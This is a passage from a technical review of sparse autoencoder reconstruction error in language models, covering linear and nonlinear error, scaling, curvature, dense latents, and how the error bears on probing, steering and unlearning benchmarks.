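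Suppose a model has a direction for dogs, at right angles to all its others, and the SAE has no latent for it. The error is then the dog part of the activation. A matrix can extract that part exactly, so the error is entirely linear. Suppose instead that the SAE has a dog latent, but it is inactive whenever the dog feature is weaker than 0.5. The error equals the feature's strength below 0.5 and is zero above it. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear prediction explains only a fifth of the variation in that error. The error can therefore be a nonlinear function of the activation even when the model stores the concept linearly.

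The errors were surprisingly predictable. A linear regression on the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. It explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. Little of this came from the remaining shrinkage in Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10 percent too short. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along the activation, but its cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5.

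Large SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a wider SAE won't necessarily fix a failure on a particular passage.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew by more than a factor of ten at the same L0. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in linear error. In the other layers Engels and colleagues checked, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there for much confidence in this trend. When they extrapolated from layer 20 of the 9B model, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain too.

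Zaher and colleagues point out that Gemma Scope's training budgets grew more slowly than its dictionaries, and that the widest SAEs were furthest from convergence. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the SAEs with about 131,000 latents even had higher error at an L0 of 50 than those with about 16,000. That shouldn't happen with enough training, since the larger dictionary could contain the smaller one. Some of the flattening in the Gemma results may therefore come from insufficient training, a weakness that Gao's constant does not share.

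### What the nonlinear error contains

If nonlinear error consisted of features the SAE had not yet learned, it should behave like a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular feature directions. A linear regression on the activation should then predict the error's squared length well. In one of two tests of this idea, Engels and colleagues used such regressions to predict squared lengths. The predictions were almost perfect for the activation itself, and notably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

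They also took the error from one SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear part has fewer unlearned features, but they are small. The SAE still explained about 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error, so the tests do not rule out features there.

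The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear part perhaps reduced it slightly more than expected.

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues divide the error into three sources:

```
error = features the SAE has not learned
      + a dense component that no sparse dictionary can learn
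      + mistakes on features the SAE has learned
```

They suggest that the linear error mostly comes from the first two sources and the nonlinear error mostly from the third. To check, they treated an SAE's output as if it were a real activation, removed some latents, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with noise added to the input, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with noise added to its output. But the method failed on artificial activations made from random directions, where it indicated nonlinear error even when the only problem was missing features. The error can be divided mathematically into linear and nonlinear parts, but what each part consists of is still a hypothesis.

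If that hypothesis is right, the nonlinear error weakens the optimists' case less than its name suggests, because better training should reduce mistakes on features that an SAE has already learned.

The two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error were only partly successful. In one, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search similar to the matching pursuit described earlier. With the same number of active latents, this cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The main cause is therefore probably the dictionary or the structure of the activations, rather than the encoder's choice of latents.

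In the other attempt, they predicted the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs on the parts of the model that feed into it. The predictions explained 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total. Someone tracing a circuit could use this method to replace part of an error node with latents from earlier in the model. Because the method uses additional latents, however, it does not show that a single SAE of the usual kind could do better.

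### Why both sides cite the recovered concepts

Larger SAEs recover some concepts that smaller ones leave in the error. Google DeepMind cited this as a reason for pessimism, but an optimist can take it as proof that more latents help. A critic can reply that the supply of rare concepts may be endless, and that some of the new latents only split up old concepts.

Both can be right because the error has a linear and a nonlinear part. As a dictionary grows, it captures features it was missing, which shrinks the linear error, while the nonlinear error in the middle layers barely changes. Recovered concepts therefore show that part of the error can be removed, but they are almost no evidence about the rest.

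In Gao's formula for GPT-4 at k = 32, the constant makes up a little under half of the error with 131,072 latents and about two-thirds with 16.8 million. The larger dictionary may well have millions of additional useful latents, but under the formula, adding more would not remove most of its remaining error.

### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

Researchers also disagree about the harm the error does. In 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, compared SAE reconstruction errors with random changes of the same size to the model's activations. The SAE errors disturbed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because the result suggested that SAEs were failing in an especially damaging way that squared error did not capture.

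Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee used a different baseline in follow-up work. They moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations instead of in a completely random direction.

Suppose, for simplicity, that activations have 2,304 dimensions but vary in only 200 of them. About 9 percent of a random step's squared length falls within those 200, and the rest lies in directions the model may never use. A step from one activation toward another lies entirely within the 200. An SAE's reconstruction resembles an activation, so its error is probably more like a step between activations than a random one.

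The follow-ups seem to establish that SAE errors are about as harmful as other changes in directions the model uses, and that completely random changes are unusually harmless. These findings don't make the downstream loss gap any smaller. They also count against the idea that the error is entirely noise spread evenly over all directions, since such noise would have done much less damage. But an SAE could also cause this damage by activating the wrong latent, so the findings don't show that the error is full of missing concepts.

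### When falling error hides slow discovery

A wider SAE can reduce its error without finding many new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this for features that form curves or surfaces, such as the circle of days of the week. An SAE can use another latent to learn a rare feature or to tile the curve of a common one more finely, and they assume it does whichever reduces the loss more.

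Number the features from the most common to the rarest, and let N be the size of the dictionary. In the simplest version of the model:

```
frequency of feature i:            ∝ i^−(1+α)
loss on a feature with n latents:  ∝ n^−β

if β > α:   features found ∝ N
if β < α:   features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))
```

When β is large, adding latents to a curve soon does little to reduce the loss, so further latents go to new features. When β is small, common curves keep absorbing latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. Even a single curve can absorb most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features. The total loss follows a power law whether β is large or small, so a researcher looking only at the loss would not notice the problem.

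Michaud and colleagues do not know which case applies to real models. In their experiments on artificial shapes, β was about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the feature's strength also varied, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and then stopped benefiting from more. Real features seem to vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider the best argument against the bad case.

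Their estimates of α are even less certain. They suggest 0.07 to 0.34 by analogy with the scaling laws of language models, and 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents are active. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives a positive α only when the slope is steeper than −1, because the frequencies they measured fall with a slope between −0.57 and −0.74.

They also looked for direct signs of tiling. Neighbouring tiles should point in nearly the same direction, but in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, very few latents had such a close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead.

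This is decent evidence that no single simple curve takes up a large share of the dictionary. The check would miss coarser tiling, such as thousands of circles with a dozen latents each, because a circle needs about 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours reach a cosine similarity of 0.97.

### Curvature as a source of the floor

Zaher and colleagues asked whether the shape of the activations could explain where SAEs do badly. They measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they also estimated the intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways activations vary around a typical point) and the curvature (how far they bend away from a flat sheet).

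Extra latents reduced the error more slowly in layers with more curvature. To rule out that curvature merely stood in for depth, the researchers left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and then predicted them. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83 percent of the variation in one model and 96 percent in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone.

Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a constant like Gao's. Within each model, the constant was higher in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. The removable part of the error shrank at nearly the same rate in all three layers from the 2B model, so the higher constant explains why total error fell more slowly in the more curved layers.

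Intrinsic dimension and curvature usually rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied separately. For most of these shapes, intrinsic dimension largely determined how fast the error fell, and curvature was the best predictor of how much remained at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. These results are the clearest evidence so far that curvature can produce an error floor in SAEs trained the same way at every width.

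The error floor may not be permanent. Zaher and colleagues argue that a few active latents span a flat space, and that a curved surface cannot stay within it. The error on a tiled circle, however, falls towards zero as the tiles become smaller and more numerous. Intrinsic dimension in the six layers ranges from about 15 to 26. By the tiling rule given earlier, halving the squared error takes about 180 times as many latents on a 15-dimensional shape and about 8,200 times as many on a 26-dimensional one. The researchers leave open whether the floor would remain at unlimited width.

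### Signals that are present most of the time

SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is absent from most tokens. The high-frequency, or dense, latents that Google DeepMind had tried to remove violate this assumption, unless they are only artifacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are artifacts, using Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents evidently reflect something in the activations.

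Many of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two to cover both ends of a line. Sun and colleagues identified several functions for these latents, such as tracking the position in a sentence or paragraph and promoting next tokens that begin with a certain letter. A few help regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Deleting the direction of one of these changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than deleting random latents did.

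This suggests some of what the dense component proposed by Engels and colleagues could contain. Position in a sentence is relevant to almost every token, so a method that penalizes every active latent is poorly suited to representing it. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate channel for a small number of dense directions, which implies that the original sparsity assumption was incomplete. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

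### What a much wider SAE would show

If the error is an engineering problem, it should keep falling in a much wider SAE, provided training improves along with the width. Most of the new latents should represent concepts the smaller SAE lacked, and the nonlinear error should fall too.

If sparse dictionaries are the wrong model, the error at a fixed L0 should level off as the dictionary grows, and it should level off highest in the most curved layers. Many new latents would be finer versions of old ones. A dictionary of small subspaces, or one with a dense channel, should do better with the same resources.

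Gao and colleagues' formula gives an FVU of about 0.25 for an SAE on GPT-4 with a billion latents, 32 of them active. If the whole error instead shrank as fast as the removable part, starting from its value at 16.8 million latents, the FVU would be about 0.15.

Researchers who use SAEs only for discovery could accept either number. They expect a wider dictionary to keep supplying new hypotheses, so a large SAE full of near-duplicate features would disappoint them even if its error were low.

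Any such test would be fair only if the SAE were trained on enough tokens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would therefore take about 15 times as many tokens. With fewer, the SAE's error could level off even if the optimists were right.

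## Whether smaller error would improve practical tasks

Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority mainly because of SAEs' poor results on tasks. Reducing reconstruction error through wider dictionaries and better training would count against that decision only if it also improved those results. Whether it would improve them depends on why SAEs did badly.

### Lost information and scattered information

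Smith and colleagues used their probe on reconstructions to distinguish between two possible problems. An SAE may lose information that a task needs, or it may spread that information over more latents than a sparse probe can use. A smaller reconstruction error would help only with the first problem.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of scattering. Suppose an SAE has two latents, and everything relevant to the task is in the strength of one of them, z₁. A second SAE mixes the two latents and changes its decoder directions to match:

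```
z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2
```

Both SAEs give the same reconstruction for every input. A probe on both new latents can recover z₁ exactly, because their sum is √2 · z₁. But if z₁ and z₂ are independent and vary equally, each new latent on its own explains only half the variance in z₁. Real SAEs have less freedom, since their latents' strengths can't be negative. The example shows only that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful individual latents.

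A linear probe on the reconstruction and a sparse probe should give different results in the two cases:

| What the SAE did with the information | Linear probe on the reconstruction | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lost it | Worse than on the original activation | Poor, even with many latents |
| Scattered it | As good as on the original activation | Poor with few latents, better with more |

DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment found evidence of both scattering and loss. Scattering explains nearly all of the single-latent probes' failure on prompts like the training data. The probe on the reconstruction fell short mainly on out-of-distribution prompts, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the finetuned one, which suggests that some information was also lost.

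When a sparse probe performs poorly, that result alone can't show whether the SAE lost the information or spread it across latents. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' checks for that task.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) has clearer evidence that SAEs lose information, though for image models. The researchers trained classifiers on SAE latents with and without the activation function that sets most latents to zero. For the sparsest SAEs, accuracy was higher without it. The activation function had apparently discarded information that the encoder's matrix had kept.

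### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test of SAE probes than DeepMind did. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best on average, and repeated the main comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B.

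The SAE probes were ordinary sparse probes on 16 or 128 latents. The five baselines, which worked on the original activation, were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on the activation's main directions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. If they had instead chosen the method with the best test score, the one with the most variants might have won by luck.

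With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this because SAEs lose information. They hoped a small set of meaningful latents would make up for the loss in harder conditions, where an ordinary probe has trouble finding the right direction.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
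|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | From 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight test sets, for example with translated text or altered names | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

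A latent for living rooms failed on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase. The SAE might represent that phrase with other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, and a linear probe on the reconstructions would help show which.

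Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the poor generalisation. They had a language model read descriptions of eight latents and rank them by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This resembles the fairer test that Marks had proposed, with a model in place of the human reader. Dropping the latents raised the AUROC on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift in the data. So the relevant latents often failed to generalise.

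### Lower error without better probes

If lost information were the main problem, probes should work better on SAEs with lower error. In this study, probes did work better on SAEs with a higher L0, which generally reconstruct better. Wider SAEs also reconstruct better at a given L0, but probes on them did no better on average. A higher L0 gives a probe more active latents, so its benefit may have little to do with the error.

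The researchers then compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka SAEs. Error at a given L0 had fallen considerably over that period. Probes with 16 latents performed slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. They suggested training SAEs for usefulness or interpretability, even if that somewhat increased error.

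This comparison could miss a benefit, because a newer SAE could keep more information in a form that a probe with 16 latents can't use. Yin and colleagues' results for the Rational SAE partly address this, since their probes used the whole dictionary and still didn't gain from the SAE's lower error. But accuracy was already about 94 percent, so their tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit.

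Like Marks, a commenter on Subhash and Josh's post doubted that even an ideal SAE would win such a test. They argued that if the model does not represent the answer as a direction at layer 20, the baselines can still combine many weakly related directions, which a probe on a few latents cannot do. The commenter thought a fair test would allow a different layer for each method. Someone who replied agreed that this could favour SAEs somewhat but expected little difference, and also agreed that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovery.

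The objection is good. It means that poor results from sparse probes don't prove that the dictionary is bad, and that even a perfect dictionary might not improve those results.

### Favourable results and stronger baselines

The best-known favourable case for SAE probes is Anthropic's biology-misuse classifier. The SAE probes used the highest value of each latent over the whole prompt, and the baseline used the highest value of each activation entry. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this baseline is weak because a single activation entry usually has no particular meaning, and they found that it worked poorly.

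They tried the method on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets, rising to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. When the researchers gave the baselines a probe that could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. Anthropic's result came from a single dataset, which may be one of the few where SAEs help.

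Another study, by Gallifant and colleagues, found an advantage for SAE probes on safety-related datasets. It used the full dictionary and converted each latent to on or off, but compared its probes only with single-token baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion, it made their probes worse.

Strong baselines also matched SAEs at finding faults in datasets. In one dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled grammatical. Most of the strongest examples were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25 percent of a sample of 1,000 sentences. But an ordinary linear probe revealed the same problem, through the sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently classified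 as ungrammatical.

The SAE's one advantage here was on the mislabelled sentences, where the single latent classified grammaticality more accurately than the ordinary probe did, presumably because the SAE had learned that latent without the faulty labels. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

In a second dataset, the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. Using the SAE, the researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. They later found the same difference by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that its strongest activations were mostly on punctuation.

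Subhash and Josh still thought the SAE was much easier to use for this, because a public website already described its latents. They also expected their simple method to miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest clue in the data. Both are practical reasons to use an existing SAE, but neither depends on the SAE having low error.

### Equal error, different information

The strongest evidence that error is a poor measure of usable information is a proof in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, July 2026). It shows that two SAEs can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. Suppose a model has two equally strong and equally common concepts that never occur together, and one SAE has a latent only for the first concept while another has a latent only for the second. Their errors are equal, but someone who needs to detect the first concept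 can use only the first SAE.

Squared error also gives more weight to some information than a probe would. Deshpande compares the cost of dropping one direction, with variance s, by each standard:

```
cost in squared error:    s
cost to linear probes:    (s / (s + c))²
```

This applies to a simplified case in which a reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions and the probe's targets are random. The constant c depends on how strongly the probe's training penalises large weights. Dropping one direction with variance 100 adds 100 to the squared error, and so does dropping 25 directions with variance 4. With c = 1, the harm to linear probes is about 1 in the first case and 16 in the second. A probe can amplify a weak signal, so extra variance in a direction that is already easy to read hardly helps the probe.

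Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with both terms in the loss. Deshpande measured the damage to linear probes by fitting probes to the original activations and to the reconstructions, using the same targets, and comparing their predictions. In three pairs of training runs, the new SAEs did 10.6 to 11.4 percent less of this damage than ordinary SAEs, while the squared error differed by less than a third of a percent. The new SAE did clearly better on about two-thirds of random targets, and the ordinary one did better on about 9 percent.

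The reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly less than before, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a standard test in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. On a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes with five latents did very slightly worse, with AUROC 0.004 lower on average across 60 groups of concepts.

So the new SAEs kept more information for linear probes without concentrating it in fewer latents. This directly supports treating information loss and scattering as separate problems, though the evidence comes from small models and mostly from random targets rather than meaningful concepts. It also suggests that researchers could reduce information loss without reducing the total error. In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande specified which family of targets the training should protect, and the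 damage to those targets fell by 25 percent. Someone who knows in advance what to detect can do this, but could also just train a linear probe.

### Steering and the error term

For steering, one can work out the role of reconstruction error exactly. In a common procedure, researchers set one latent j to a chosen strength α, decode the result, and add the original error back. Using f_j for the latent's original strength and d_j for its direction:

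```
new activation = x̂ + (α − f_j) · d_j + (x − x̂)
               = x + (α − f_j) · d_j
```

This kind of steering can work despite a large reconstruction error because the reconstruction cancels out. If it works badly, the direction is wrong, the researchers picked the wrong latent, or they used the wrong strength.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of steering. They took lists of 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 144 examples, half of which expressed the concept. The researchers then steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent:

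```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, was best at steering the model, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse at both steering and detecting concepts than a vector computed as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Wu and colleagues' own supervised method, which learns a single direction for both tasks, was competitive on both.

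The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent, but the descriptions may have been wrong. They were also based on the texts on which each latent is active, so they may not describe what amplifying the latent does.

### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the latents' automatic descriptions were at fault, so they replaced them with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" or "dinosaur". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, removed rare tags and any latents that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, tuning the strength separately for each.

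On several forums, the latents did about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small set of added weights. They did not match prompting. Some of the successes were odd. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2 for the alcohol latent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than in products.

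The result is good evidence that the dictionary contains directions that can steer the model, and that AxBench underestimated them. SAEs with about 10 active latents per token (L0) steered about as well as SAEs with more. Since reconstruction error depends heavily on L0, this suggests that error isn't what limits steering.

But using labels gives up much of the original case for SAEs, which was that they find concepts without labels. Anyone who has labelled posts about baseball can get a steering vector without an SAE by subtracting the average activation on other posts from the average on the baseball posts. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with scores AxBench reported for other concepts, so they did not show that their latents beat such a vector on the same labels. They also kept only the best matches, while AxBench required every method to handle its whole list of concepts.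 They did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reports a more favourable comparison with prompting, again using labels. The task was to make a model ask a certain kind of question about a topic, such as its causes or alternatives. Morise collected 10,000 to 16,000 example questions of each kind, measured how often each latent was active on them, and combined latents into a vector that should bring the model's activity closer to that pattern. This beat a prompt in five of seven cases on Gemma-2-9B. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B with a newly trained SAE, so Jørgensen and Hansen's failure on that model may not apply to every SAE trained on it.

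### Ninety SAEs compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, studied which SAEs steer well. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, and scored each on automated interpretability and on AxBench-style steering. For every pair of SAEs, they checked whether the one that scored higher on one measure also scored higher on the other. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. The last column below converts τ to the percentage of pairs that agree, ignoring ties.

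| Measures compared | τ | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and steering | 0.30 | 65% |
| Interpretability and steering with selected latents | 0.08 | 54% |
| Variance explained and steering | −0.20 | 40% |
| Loss recovered and steering | −0.24 | 38% |

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer somewhat better, but the link almost disappeared once the researchers used only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Selecting latents this way at least roughly doubled average steering scores. This probably overstates the gain, because the researchers tried several selections for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Selecting the most interpretable tenth of the latents instead lowered steering scores on both Gemma models and raised them by 10 percent on Qwen-2.5-3B.

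In the last two rows, lower error goes with worse steering. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that training for reconstruction does not train for control, but the rows pool SAEs with very different L0. An SAE with 820 active latents reconstructs better than one with 50, and its latents are usually harder to interpret. The worse steering may therefore come from the higher L0 and not from the lower error. Only a comparison at equal L0 could show whether reducing the error helps or hurts, and the researchers made such a comparison for interpretability but not for reconstruction.

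### Removing knowledge or behaviour

The error matters more when researchers want to remove a concept from a model. Setting a latent to zero leaves behind any part of the concept that is in the error, as in the earlier example of gender latents.

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model unlearn knowledge relevant to bioweapons by fixing related latents at set values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this worked less well than existing unlearning methods. It's plausible that some of the knowledge remained in the reconstruction error, or that the latents also covered unrelated knowledge, but the summary result isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

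In another 2024 project, when labelled data were scarce, SAEs did better than baselines at stopping a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. Wu and colleagues cite this as a favourable exception among mixed results for SAE steering. Regular expressions are narrow and distinctive, so an SAE may well have latents that capture them almost completely. Knowledge about biology is spread over many topics, and removing it without damaging the rest of what the model knows is harder for any method.

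### What a perfect reconstruction could gain

A perfect reconstruction is identical to the original activation, so with lower error, a probe on the reconstruction can at most match an ordinary linear probe. For SAEs to outperform that probe at detection, the latents themselves have to help, for example by letting a probe learn from fewer examples or by leaving out misleading patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for those benefits and did not find them.

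Reconstruction error is therefore probably a secondary cause of the failures at detection, and it contributes almost nothing directly to the failures at steering. It may matter most for unlearning and for monitors that must work on unusual prompts, though the main evidence about monitors is a single DeepMind experiment.

Researchers could measure the effect of error much more directly by training SAEs with the same width and L0 but different errors. They could then use the 113 datasets to compare linear probes on the activations, linear probes on the reconstructions and sparse probes. If lost information is the main problem, the reconstruction probes and the sparse probes should both improve as the error falls. If scattering is the main problem, the reconstruction probes should already perform close to the level of the activation probes, and the sparse probes should stay well below that level.
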